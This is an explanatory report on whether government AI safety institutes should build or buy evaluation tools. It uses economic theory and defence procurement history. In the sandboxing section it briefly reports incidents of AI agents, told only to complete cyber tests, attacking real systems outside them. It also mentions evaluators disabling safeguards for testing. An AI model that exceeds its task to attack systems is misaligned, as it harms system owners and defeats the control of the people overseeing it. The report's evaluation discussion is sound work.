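# Make or buy decisions for government AI safety evaluation and assurance tools

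## What does a government AI safety evaluator need, and who can supply it?

Several governments now run offices that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a chemical weapon or breaking into a company's network. Most people call these offices AI safety institutes, although the two best known have dropped "safety" from their names. A test needs software, computing power, specialist staff and access to a model that a private company usually owns. An institute can produce some of this itself and has to get the rest from others. Economists call the choice between the two a make-or-buy decision. Governments have long made such decisions about warships and nuclear safety analysis. With AI, the possible suppliers include contractors, small non-profits and the companies whose models the government wants to check.

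The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began work in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name on 14 February 2025. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes AISI's mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe the most advanced ("frontier") models are. In its first year it concentrated on misuse for chemical, biological and cyber attacks, effects on people and society, models' ability to act autonomously, and the strength of developers' safeguards. AISI is not a regulator and cannot block a model, and it tests a company's private models only if the company agrees.

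The American counterpart has had three names in about three years. It started as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. In June 2025 NIST announced the institute's conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (NIST, 2025). On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order for federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Hendrix, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, 2026). By 12 October Reuters was using the present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

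The centre's official tasks, which NIST lists under *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, and checks of foreign models for back doors. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's. It also describes a centre that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and whose officials the administration had recently asked to report informally to a White House office. However, NIST's page still features an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June 2026, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people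 do harmful things. Guidance still comes out, but in August Congress began asking about the missing reports on how safely particular systems perform.

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has a different job because the EU has a law to enforce, the AI Act of 2024, which puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Article 92 lets the Commission, acting through the Office, evaluate such a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it on its behalf, so the law already allows for both making and buying. Companies also test their own models under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that the code requires these tests to be internally valid, to hold up outside the laboratory and to be reproducible. The network's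 members are the EU, the UK, the US and seven other countries, including Japan, Kenya and Singapore.

### One test from start to finish

On 1 December 2026 AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which reports the results of running three OpenAI models on Zero Energy. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which testers measure how far an AI agent can carry an attack. The testing is a convenient example because, in principle, a different supplier could have provided almost every part of it.

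Before testing an AI system, an evaluator needs a risk model, which describes how a particular ability could lead to a particular harm, and in whose hands. AISI's staff argued in their early lessons that without one, nobody can translate a test score into an assessment of risk. The risk model also shapes the details of the test. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should imitate one, perhaps by copying real exchanges between such people and AI systems. Much of the necessary information about threat actors is sensitive, which gives a state body an advantage that few contractors can match.

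An evaluator also needs test content. In the common "capture the flag" format, a designer hides a piece of text in a target system for the agent to find, and deliberately leaves a way in. Zero Energy instead uses an enterprise network that was designed against a model of likely threats and put through a security review, with no planted route to compromise. An agent that gets in has therefore found an unintended weakness. For other risks, the content might be a bank of questions, a scenario for human experts to explore with the model, or a study that compares people using AI with people using an internet search.

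Test content goes stale, which makes it an unusual thing to own. Models may have seen public questions in training, and a test no longer separates strong models once they all score near the top. The Network advises evaluators to check for both problems and to keep questions or answers private where they can. A test can also be out of date as soon as it is published. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the model solved Zero Energy, a cyber range AISI had only just introduced, in all 12 runs. The range is already close to useless for measuring progress beyond that model.

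An evaluator also needs testing infrastructure. AISI has published much of its own in an *Engineering Playbook*, which divides the infrastructure into five layers called Evaluate, Isolate, Connect, Run and Scale.

A government evaluator needs an evaluation framework, which is software that gives a model tasks, records what happens and scores the results. AISI's framework is Inspect, which it released as open source in May 2024. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made tests. A good framework makes tests repeatable and lets evaluators compare different companies' models on the same terms.

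AI agents need to be isolated because they write and run code that no person has checked. Evaluators confine that code to a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Inspect stays outside and sends in the commands that the model requests, as AISI explains in its account of the sandboxing tools. AISI has also helped the US centre and the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research to adopt these tools. In several recent incidents, agents told only to complete a cyber test attacked real systems outside it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests of this behaviour in which other language models generated the whole environment, so no command reached a real machine.

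Connect sits between the researchers and the companies whose models they call, and gives the institute an audit trail and control over spending. It cannot supply the access itself. Only the developer can grant the access an evaluator most wants, so the choice between making and buying does not quite fit here. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release and with the filters that block cyber misuse switched off, terms no ordinary customer gets. Other governments can also interfere with access. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until US officials had reviewed them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

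Access is also voluntary in the United States. Executive Order 14409 asks developers to give the government certain models for up to 30 days before selected partners receive them. The administration finalised its voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the administration had still not released the text.

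Run and Scale supply the computing. Run is the platform a researcher works from, including its machines, data and processing power. Scale covers supercomputer-sized jobs, which matter mostly for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone with enough hardware can operate them. For a closed model, the developer handles the computing and the tester pays by use.

Once everything is connected, somebody still has to get the model to show what it can do, which evaluators call elicitation. It includes rewording prompts, adjusting settings, training the model further on similar tasks, getting round safeguards, and building scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools and feeds results back to it. Too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. Tuning these methods on the same tasks that are later scored makes it look stronger than it is, so careful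 teams keep separate sets. AISI's staff admitted in 2024 that they had a long way to go before they could claim to elicit as much from a model as a motivated attacker might.

Grading is easy on a cyber range, since the agent either compromised the network or failed to. Open-ended answers are harder to grade, so experts write a rubric, a language model applies it, and people score a sample to check whether the automatic grader can be trusted. The Network warns that evaluators who decide to automate are drawn towards measuring whatever a machine can score, even if the real concern lies elsewhere.

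The remaining need is judgement. Somebody has to decide how well a break-in on a simulated network indicates real-world harm, and whether the result is bad enough to act on. In 2024 AISI hoped to settle part of this in advance by defining which results would cross a danger threshold, but it called that a longer-term ambition. Staff also use judgement earlier, when they decide which results deserve a closer look. AISI's pilot scheme began with automated tests that took one to two weeks, including the write-up. It reserved the most intensive work, which could take several weeks, for models that had already produced surprising results.

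### Evaluation and assurance

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what somebody can make it do. Assurance is the evidence and argument used to justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe. People often confuse the two, but the difference is important to a buyer.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which shows that it can break into a network like Zero Energy under those conditions. Twelve failures would have been much weaker evidence that it cannot, because better scaffolding might have turned some of them into successes. The result does not cover the public product, because AISI disabled the safeguards. A cyber range does not measure how well those safeguards hold, who can get round them, or how fast OpenAI would notice, and an argument that the released model is acceptably safe would need evidence on all three.

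In 2024 AISI thought the science was too young for independent tests to work as certification, and it warned against basing strong claims on automated tests alone. The Network's guide for outside evaluators does not cover how to interpret results. A government that buys test results therefore still has to make the safety argument itself or find someone it trusts to make it.

### The possible suppliers

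A safety institute has six main ways to get what it needs:

- In-house work: the institute's own staff design and run the test.
- Joint work with contractors: a company and the institute develop something together, as Scale AI and the US centre did with DualChem, a 600-question chemistry test that FedScoop covered in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).
- Grants to third parties: the government pays a university or non-profit to do research and leaves most of the design to the recipient.
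- The developer's own tests: the company that trained the model evaluates it and passes on the results.
- Open-source software: the institute takes code that anyone may use and modify, and pays only for the people and machines to run it.
- Sponsored laboratories: the government relies on a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a non-profit laboratory with a long-term government sponsor and limits on outside work.

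Using federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) to evaluate frontier models is still mostly a proposal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that the Defense Department appoint FFRDCs as third-party assessors, on the grounds that they take no money from the developers and already have secure facilities. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST runs AI centres with MITRE, a non-profit that operates several FFRDCs, but those centres are meant to speed up AI development and adoption.

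Some arrangements fall between the categories. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Because the companies would pay the auditors, a government that relied on the findings would be getting something between a developer's own test and a third party's.

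Three considerations decide whether any of these routes is a good one: lock-in, independence and capability. Lock-in means that changing supplier costs so much that the buyer stays on poor terms. Independence concerns whether the people who produce a result gain or lose by what it shows. Capability concerns who has the skill to do the work well, and whether the institute keeps enough skill to notice when a supplier has done it badly. It depends on the buyer as much as on the task. AISI's budget is eight times larger than the US centre's, so AISI can sensibly build things that the US centre would have to obtain elsewhere.

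The considerations also favour different choices for different parts of the same test, so an institute has to decide separately for each part whether to make or buy it. Apollo Research dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. Inspect's code is open, so Apollo can alter it or keep using an old version if it dislikes AISI's changes. An institute that rents a private question bank can do neither, and it may not be able to inspect the questions. Only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model. Scale would like to build tests for every domain the government cares about, but its head of policy told FedScoop that analysing the results has to be the government's job.

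## When do economists say an organisation should make rather than buy?

Economists have a general theory about where to draw lines like Scale's between building tests and analysing the results. They first developed it to solve a puzzle about private firms and later applied it to governments.

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase asked why so much work is done inside firms, where managers tell people what to do, when market prices can coordinate people's plans without anyone in charge. He answered that using a market has costs, because a buyer has to find out prices, negotiate with suppliers and agree a contract for each piece of work. Hiring an employee replaces these contracts with a single one, in which the employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. This is especially useful to a buyer who cannot say in advance exactly what work it will need.

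Doing work in-house also has costs. As an organisation grows, its managers have more to keep track of and make worse decisions. Coase concluded that a firm will take on work until organising one more task inside costs as much as buying it outside. Economists now use the term transaction costs for the costs of finding a supplier, writing a contract, checking delivery, renegotiating and enforcing. Coase's rule is convincing but hard to use by itself, because it does not identify which tasks are expensive to buy.

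### What makes a purchase risky

Oliver Williamson, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent much of his career trying to identify when an organisation should make rather than buy. In the published text of his Nobel lecture, Williamson (2018) contrasts his approach, transaction cost economics, with theories that concentrate on getting incentives right before anyone signs a contract. His approach concentrates on how the parties manage their relationship afterwards.

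He assumes that people cannot foresee everything and that some of them will take advantage of gaps in a contract. Either problem would be manageable alone, because honest parties could fill gaps fairly as they appeared, and parties with perfect foresight would leave none. Together, the two problems mean that every contract of any complexity is incomplete and that the gaps can leave a party worse off.

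How serious the problems of buying from a supplier are depends mainly on asset specificity, which is how much of an investment's value is lost if it is moved to another use or partner. A delivery van has almost none, since any firm can use it. A mould that presses one car model's doors has a great deal, and so does an engineer's ten years of experience with one reactor. A safety institute that trains its staff on one supplier's test software makes the same kind of investment.

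Specific investments change the relationship between buyer and supplier. Ten firms may bid for a contract, and the competition keeps the price down. A few years later, the winner has equipment, data and experience that the other nine lack, and the buyer has arranged its own work around the winner. At renewal, the buyer faces something close to a monopolist. Williamson called this change the fundamental transformation.

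Uncertainty makes this worse, because the parties have to renegotiate when circumstances change. It hardly matters to a buyer of paper clips, who can go to another shop. Frequency also matters, because an in-house team has costs that do not shrink when there is no work, so it pays for itself only if the organisation needs the work regularly.

Williamson therefore expected organisations to buy standard things on the open market and to make things that are specific to them, subject to change and in constant demand. For cases in between, he expected long-term contracts with extra protections, such as audit rights, arbitration or a second supplier. He did not think making was better in general. A manager can settle a dispute between two departments by giving an order, which a buyer cannot do with an outside firm, but employees who keep none of the savings have less reason to cut costs.

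### A hold-up with numbers

Economists call it hold-up when one party exploits the other's dependence to get better terms after an investment has been made. Suppose a ministry wants a simulator to train operators of one particular reactor design. The simulator would be worth £10 million to the ministry, and a contractor can build it for £6 million, so the project would create £4 million of value. They agree a price of £8 million, and the contract lets the ministry cancel if the safety rules change.

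Suppose a contractor spends £6 million building a simulator for a ministry, which cancels when the rules change. The ministry still wants a simulator, and this one would be worth £10 million to it after modifications that cost almost nothing, so the two sides bargain again. If the talks fail, the contractor can sell the machine elsewhere for only £1 million, and the ministry gets nothing. A deal is therefore worth £9 million more to the two of them than no deal. If they split that evenly, the contractor receives £1 million plus £4.5 million, or £5.5 million, and loses £500,000 on a project that was well worth doing.

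A contractor who expects this will refuse to build, or will ask for so much money in advance that the ministry gives up. Suppose instead that the simulator could be sold elsewhere for £3 million. The contractor would then get £6.5 million from the same bargaining, and would go ahead. It would break even at a resale value of £2 million. The contractor's skill and costs are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the specificity of the investment.

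The contractor can also exploit the ministry. Suppose the ministry has paid for the simulator and spent another £3 million retraining its operators and rewriting its procedures around it, while the contractor has kept the source code. Any competent firm would maintain a simulator like this for £1 million a year. But without the source code, a new firm would have to start with a new simulator, and the ministry would have to spend the £3 million on retraining and procedures again, even if the new simulator were free. So the existing contractor can ask for nearly £4 million at the next renewal before switching would save the ministry money.

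The extra £3 million is a transfer from taxpayers to the contractor, so an economist counting everybody's gains might not count it as a loss. The waste comes from what people do to avoid such situations, such as refusing good projects, hiring lawyers, or buying an inferior standard product because it is easier to replace. If the ministry owned the simulator and its code, the contractor would have much less bargaining power, but also much less reason to improve the simulator.

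### When a contractor cuts corners

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) model the make-or-buy decision in *The Proper Scope of Government*, with prisons as the main example. They assume that renegotiation goes smoothly and loses no value. The loss happens earlier, when the person running the service decides where to put effort.

The model has a government, G, and a manager, M, who runs a facility such as a prison. They sign a contract for a basic service at a fixed price. The contract leaves many things open, and whoever owns the facility decides those. M can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. The benefit to society, B, and the cost of running the service, C, are:

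B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e)

Here c(e) is the money saved by cutting costs, b(e) is the quality lost as a result, and β(i) is the gain from quality improvements after paying for them. Both sides can see these amounts, but neither can prove them to a court, so they cannot write them into the contract. The contract's wording also allows both the cost cuts and the quality improvements. For example, a prison manager might hire cheaper guards without breaking any clause.

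If M is a private contractor, M owns the facility and can cut costs without the government's approval, while the government bears the whole loss of quality. M is not paid for improvements that the contract does not mention, so M has to negotiate a new agreement with the government, and the two split the gain equally. If M is a public employee, both cost cuts and improvements need the government's approval, so the two bargain over the savings from a cost cut minus the loss of quality. An employee also has a weaker bargaining position, because the government can hire somebody else to carry out part of the idea. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, is the part that cannot go ahead without M, so an employee with λ = 1 is irreplaceable.

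Each manager adds effort until one more unit yields exactly one unit of personal reward. The prime marks denote the gain or loss from that last unit.

| | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Private contractor | c′(e) = 1 | ½β′(i) = 1 |
| Public employee | ½λ[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 | ½λβ′(i) = 1 |

In the model, contractors cut costs too much because they ignore the resulting harm to quality, b′(e), while employees cut costs too little. Both invest too little in improving quality, and employees invest less than contractors unless the government could not use any of the employees' improvements without them (λ = 1).

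Some invented numbers make it easier to see when each arrangement wins. Let c(e) = 12√e, b(e) = e and λ = ½. The contractor puts 36 units of effort into cutting costs. That saves 72 but destroys 36 of quality, so after counting the effort society gains nothing. The employee puts in only 1.44 units, and society gains about 11.5. The most that anyone could achieve is 18. The total then depends on how valuable the quality ideas are:

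| Net gain to society | Quality ideas worth little, β(i) = 8√i | Quality ideas worth a lot, β(i) = 20√i |
|---|---|---|
| Private contractor | 12.0 | 75.0 |
| Public employee | 18.5 | 55.3 |

In the right-hand column, the contractor cuts corners but still delivers a cheaper and better service. Hart and colleagues prove that costs are always lower under private ownership, while quality can be higher or lower.

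"The Proper Scope of Government" also proves when each option is better. Contracting out is better if cost cuts do little harm to quality, or if there is little cost to cut and employees have weak incentives to improve anything. Public provision is better if the harm from cost cuts nearly cancels the savings and either quality ideas matter little or employees are nearly as keen to develop them as a contractor would be. People who oppose privatisation because contractors cut corners often forget the condition about quality ideas.

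There is an easy case for contracting out rubbish collection, since a badly paid collector can do only limited damage. There is also a case for contracting out weapons, even though skimping on a missile could be disastrous, because the government can require the missile to meet precise performance targets before paying, and new ideas in weapons design are very valuable.

Hart and colleagues make what they call a plausible theoretical case for keeping prisons public. Private prisons were perhaps 10% cheaper, largely because public guards earned about 15% more. A good contract could specify meals and medical care in detail, but it could not specify precisely when guards may use force or how good they should be. In a fifteen-month comparison in Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, against 21 and 51 at two state prisons, and 30 uses of force, against 4 and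 6. The state played down these figures because the prisons may have counted differently, and three prisons are a very small sample.

The model leaves out user choice and cost-plus contracts, both of which matter to a government buyer. If users can judge quality and switch providers, a contractor who skimps loses business, which makes the case for contracting much stronger. Hart and colleagues think this applies to schools but much less to hospitals, whose patients often cannot tell whether their care was good. The model also assumes that nobody can verify costs, which rules out cost-plus contracts, where the government reimburses whatever the contractor spends and adds a fee. These contracts give the contractor less reason to skimp on quality or to save money.

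Economists also consider what happens when politicians are selfish. A corrupt politician can extract a bigger bribe by selling a prison than by appointing its warden, because the buyer will later have bargaining power over the government, whereas the warden can be sacked at once. Corruption therefore leads to too much contracting out, while patronage, meaning public jobs in exchange for votes, leads to too little.

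### Probity

Williamson (1999), in *Public and Private Bureaucracies*, asks why every government relies on public bureaucracy when nearly everyone thinks it is inefficient. He argues that bureaucracy, like any other arrangement, works well for some transactions and badly for others. He concentrates on what the political scientist James Q. Wilson called sovereign transactions, particularly foreign affairs.

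In foreign affairs, Williamson thinks the main danger is a failure of probity, by which he means the loyalty and honesty with which people carry out the task. An ambassador might slant a report to please somebody other than the government. The report would cost no more than an honest one and might not breach a contract. If the government acted on it, no court could repair the harm by awarding damages.

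Williamson argues that the features people dislike in public agencies offer some protection here. Staff have no reason to skimp because they keep none of the savings. Secure jobs give them a reason to learn the agency's business and make it harder for outsiders to pressure them. Detailed procedures leave a record, and elected leaders choose the head of the agency. These features also make an agency slow and expensive, which he thinks is justified for a few tasks.

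Williamson concludes that no private firm can reproduce a public bureaucracy, even with regulators supervising it. The government could try to achieve this with a strict contract that reimbursed the firm's costs so that it gained nothing by skimping, guaranteed its staff job security, and let the government write its procedures and approve its chief executive. But the firm would then essentially be a public agency with private shareholders.

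He also treats bureaucracy as a last resort, after markets, long-term contracts and regulated firms. He counts an arrangement as efficient unless someone can describe a better one that could actually be put in place, so showing that an agency falls short of an ideal is not enough to call it inefficient. This stops probity from being used as an excuse to do everything in-house. A foreign ministry needs loyal diplomats, but it can buy its office cleaning.

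Hart and colleagues also want to keep foreign policy inside government, for reasons closer to hold-up. Nobody can write down in advance what a foreign ministry will have to do, so if Russia renounced communism, the government would have to pay a private contractor to change policy. They argue that the government could not recover such payments in advance by auctioning the contract, because no contractor could raise enough money and a bank would not lend it, knowing that the contractor could then hold up the bank.

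Their argument about armed forces is closer to Williamson's. A government that suspects a general of treason can dismiss him immediately, but with a private army it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, which might come too late.

Probity is harder to test than asset specificity, since nobody has a good measure of it and any agency with a budget to defend can claim to need it. Loyalty can also conflict with candour, so an official who checks on the leadership should not be too loyal to it. *Governance as integrity* (2019), a case study of internal oversight at the United Nations, criticises Williamson's framework and looks at independence alongside probity as an attribute of the task. Considering both seems right for inspection work, because a government tester needs to be loyal enough to keep secrets and independent enough to report a result that ministers would rather not hear.

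### Aircraft parts, engines and city services

Masten (1984), in *The Organization of Production*, studied which components a contractor in a large aerospace programme made itself and which it bought. Components that were both complex and specialised to this one buyer had a 92% chance of being made in-house. The figure was 31% for specialised but simple components, and 2% or less for components that other firms could also use, even if they were complex.

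This is close to what Williamson would expect. Complexity makes a contract harder to write, but that does little harm if the buyer can easily switch suppliers. However, the study covers one company and one programme, and people who have always made a part themselves may tend to see it as specialised.

Once an organisation has decided to buy, it must also decide how much detail to put in the contract. A detailed contract protects both sides against later opportunism, but it takes time and money to write, and much of that work is wasted if circumstances change. *The Efficiency of Incomplete Contracts* (Crocker and Reynolds, 1993) examines how the US Air Force set prices when it bought engines. It uses the pricing method to measure how complete each contract was. A firm fixed price is settled at signing, while looser methods leave some of the price to later negotiation.

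In his doctoral thesis, Reynolds (1989) attributed the tightness of these contracts to how far off the work was, how uncertain the technology was and the firm's reputation. The later article found that contracts were looser when the work was further off or the technology less settled, and tighter when the contractor had a history of disputes. Crocker and Reynolds concluded that the parties chose the level of detail that kept the total cost of contracting down. They inferred this from the parties' choices and did not observe what would have happened under other contracts.

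The best evidence on governments comes from American cities. *Contracting for Government Services* (Levin and Tadelis, a 2007 working paper published in a journal in 2010) uses surveys of 1,043 cities, covering 41,227 pairs of a city and a service. City employees did all the work in 60% of these pairs. Private contractors did at least some of it in 20%, and another public agency had the contract in 12%. In the rest, the city used a rarer method or did not record one.

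Levin and Tadelis then asked 23 city managers to rate 30 of the services on how hard it was to measure quality, how unpredictable the work was, and how hard it would be to replace a contractor. They combined the ratings into a single measure of contracting difficulty. When difficulty rose by one standard deviation, the chance of private contracting fell by 8 to 10 percentage points, from an average of 20%. Police work was the hardest to contract for, and meter reading and vehicle towing were the easiest. Cities also tended to keep services in-house when residents cared more about their quality.

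Legal services were an exception to the pattern, because managers rated them hard to specify, yet cities often contracted them out. Levin and Tadelis explain this by how lawyers charge. In their model, a buyer pays for either time or results and never gains by specifying both. Employees are usually paid for time and contractors for results, but outside lawyers bill by the hour, so nobody has to write down what good legal work looks like. A government that hires consultants by the day also avoids the difficulty of specifying results, but it has to supervise people who work for someone else.

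The managers' three ratings were so closely correlated that Levin and Tadelis could not separate hold-up from the difficulty of measuring quality. Services that were hard to measure were usually also unpredictable and hard to switch. The study is therefore not proof that hold-up drives make-or-buy decisions, and Levin and Tadelis do not claim that it is.

Levin and Tadelis studied the choices cities made, and those choices may have been poor. Cities that contracted out 10% more of their services spent about 3% less per resident, but Levin and Tadelis call this evidence only suggestive. They had no systematic data on quality, so they could not tell whether the cities that spent less were getting worse services.

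Dagdeviren and Robertson also found very little support for the theory, in history or current practice, when they applied it to the choice between public and private provision of water and sanitation. Water pipes are about as specific as an asset can be, since they can't be moved to another town. Even so, England and Wales privatised their water companies in 1989, while Scotland kept its water public. Politics clearly explains a lot of these decisions. In the American data too, cities run by appointed managers contracted out somewhat more than cities run by elected mayors, and cities with organised employees contracted out less.

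### Do organisations simply make what they are good at?

Many scholars of business strategy would offer a simpler explanation that does not depend on opportunism. In their view, organisations build up skills through practice that others cannot easily copy, so they make what they do well and buy what others do better.

Masten's results fit this view almost as well as they fit Williamson's. If only one company uses a component, probably only that company understands it. Standard components, however complex, usually have specialist manufacturers who make them in large numbers. The engine contracts are harder to explain with the skills view. The Air Force could not have made its own engines in any of those years, so its skills cannot explain why some contracts were tighter than others. The dangers of contracting seem real, but that study is about how to buy and provides little evidence on whether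 to buy.

Evidence from the American cities partly supports both views. The smallest cities often turned to another public agency for services that were hard to contract, presumably because they were too small to run them well. Large cities brought these services in-house more often. A one-standard-deviation rise in contracting difficulty cut private contracting by 13.7 points in the largest cities and by 7.6 points in the smallest, which had fewer alternatives.

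The two views are easier to combine than their supporters sometimes suggest. If an outside firm can do for £6 million what would cost a ministry £9 million, the ministry should buy unless writing, policing and renegotiating the contract would cost more than £3 million. The cost of doing the work depends on each side's skill, and the cost of contracting depends on the hazards that Williamson describes. A big enough gap in skill will outweigh almost any contracting problem, and a ministry that cannot do the work at all has to buy in the short run.

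The skills view is more useful than Williamson's theory for explaining what happens over time. Williamson's theory matches each transaction separately to the arrangement that suits it, but an organisation's skill at a task depends partly on whether it chose to do the task last time. If a ministry buys for ten years because the supplier is better, the supplier will end up much better, and the ministry may have lost the people who could judge the supplier's work, even though each purchase might have been sensible on its own terms.

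Buying is also a skill that improves with practice. Levin and Tadelis found that contracting out one more service made a city 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to contract out any other. To check that this was not just because some cities like contractors, they used differences in the mix of services that cities had to provide, since a city whose other services are easy to contract out gets more practice. City managers had also told them that running contracts is a specialised skill.

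### Are public bodies too slow to do it themselves?

A more practical objection to making is that public bodies move slowly and do not reward people for good work. Hart and colleagues represent this with a low λ in their model, and they accept that it can be decisive. If new ideas are very valuable and employees get little for having them, a contractor may be the better choice even though it cuts corners, as in the right-hand column of the invented example. They would expect this to matter most in a young field where methods are still improving quickly.

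Weak incentives for public staff do not always favour buying, though. If cutting costs damages quality almost as much as it saves money, and there is little room for new ideas, public provision is better even with badly motivated staff, because an employee who does not try hard to save money does no great harm. Williamson would add that some of government's slowness is deliberate, at least where probity matters. That defence is weaker for ordinary work such as writing software, where a failed attempt does little harm and the government can try again.

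The objection is also weaker than it seems, because a slow and badly motivated agency will probably be a bad customer too. Hart and colleagues describe a detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey, that the company ESMOR ran for the US immigration service. ESMOR won the contract by bidding far below a competitor, partly by assuming lower wages. The contract specified what kind of guards to hire, but its wording allowed ESMOR to hire people whose experience was in guarding warehouse goods. In June 1995 the detainees rioted, and the guards ran away and called the police.

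Some of this happened because the contract was incomplete, as the model describes. But ESMOR had also broken the contract by failing to train its guards properly, and the immigration service did not do all it could to enforce it. The service had officials on the premises, but ESMOR told its guards not to share information with them. ESMOR also encouraged the service to reassign an officer who had complained about the centre months before the riot.

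## What did defence ministries lose when they contracted out technical judgement?

The immigration service supervised the detention centre at Elizabeth badly, even though detention centres are fairly simple to supervise. Defence ministries buy satellites and nuclear submarines, where it can take years of engineering experience just to notice a problem. A buyer with enough in-house expertise to specify, check and challenge what it buys is called an "intelligent customer" by British officials and a "smart buyer" by Americans. Hollowing out is the loss of that expertise through long reliance on contractors.

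### From arsenals to contractors

The US armed forces once designed and made many of their own weapons. The Army's Springfield Armory in Massachusetts produced muskets and rifles from the 1790s until 1968, and the Navy built warships in its own yards. The Second World War weakened this system because the government wanted far more research than its own laboratories could do. It paid universities and companies for the rest, and continued to do so during the Cold War. The Air Force relied on industry from the time it became a separate service in 1947.

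In April 1962 David Bell, President Kennedy's budget director, reported on how the government contracted for research and development. According to a historian's summary reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *Government in-house talent and the Bell Report of 1962* (2021), Bell wanted the government to keep relying heavily on contractors, but with enough competence of its own that their technical advice did not become, in practice, the technical decision. He found "a serious trend toward eroding the competence" of government laboratories, partly because contractors were competing for the same scarce people. Government contracts were therefore helping companies hire away the staff the government needed to supervise them.

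Bell's remedies were mostly about careers. He wanted the laboratories to get significant and challenging work, their directors to have more authority, and the civil service to pay more and loosen its rules on assignments. Good engineers rarely stay in a job that consists of watching other engineers, so an agency that contracts out all the interesting work will probably lose its ability to check that work. A subcommittee of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, agreed with most of Bell's conclusions that September. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Systems Development and Management* (1963) hearings examined how the Pentagon and NASA had responded.

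### Fewer people to do the buying

After the Cold War, defence budgets fell and Congress decided that too many people were employed to buy weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisition Workforce*, the defence act for 1996 required the Pentagon to cut 15,000 of these staff within a year and 25% within five years. The next year's act required another 15,000 cuts and specified that the Pentagon had to remove people from their posts, not just eliminate vacant ones.

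The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Acquisition Management* (1998) that the Pentagon's total staff fell by 17.5% between 1993 and 1997. Over the same period, the number of civilians in its acquisition organisations fell by 24%, from 292,700 to 222,100. The command that managed contracts lost about 27% of its people, and the agency that audited contracts lost about 19%.

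The DoD Office of Inspector General's *DoD Acquisition Workforce Reduction Trends and Impacts* (2000) found that the acquisition workforce halved during the 1990s, from about 460,000 to 230,000, while the value of purchases fell by only about 3% and their number rose by about 12%.

The Pentagon also adopted contracts that were supposed to need less supervision. Under "total system performance responsibility", which the Air Force favoured in the 1990s, a single contractor was responsible for making a whole system work. The government specified what the system had to achieve but stopped approving the details of the design. This is sensible if the contractor has to pay for failure, because it then has a strong reason to get the details right, but much less so if the system is so new that no company will build it at a fixed price. The F-35 fighter programme used the same approach, and the government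 ended up without much of the technical data it needed to maintain the aircraft.

Government Executive's *Officials describe risks in Army transformation program* (2007) describes lead systems integrators as contractors who do much of the work of developing a system's architecture and requirements, which governments had traditionally done themselves. An integrator therefore helps decide what the government needs and also supplies it.

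### Satellites that arrived nine years late

The Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS) is a group of satellites that detect missile launches by their heat. The Air Force gave the contractor, Lockheed Martin, total system performance responsibility in 1996. In the autumn of 2001 the Pentagon discovered that costs might grow by $2 billion and appointed an independent team to find out why.

The Air Force restructured the programme in August 2002. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2003) describes a contract with tighter management controls, better reporting, and fees tied to delivering specific capabilities. The Air Force also took back total system performance responsibility. However, GAO concluded that the changes did not address long-standing problems that still put the programme at risk.

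Events proved GAO right. Defense Industry Daily's *Budget Busters* puts the original estimate at $4.8 billion and the later cost at more than $18.8 billion. The first launch came roughly nine years late, according to GAO's *Space Acquisitions* (2017). Defense Industry Daily reports that auditors listed poor oversight among the causes, along with immature technology, unclear requirements, unstable funding and software that was harder than expected. The Air Force could not cancel the programme because it had no other way to replace its early warning of missile attack.

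### An army designed with its supplier

Future Combat Systems was the US Army's plan to replace most of its fighting vehicles with 14 lighter weapon systems, some unmanned, connected by a new information network. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) put the likely investment at at least $163 billion. In May 2003 the Army hired Boeing, assisted mainly by SAIC, as lead systems integrator.

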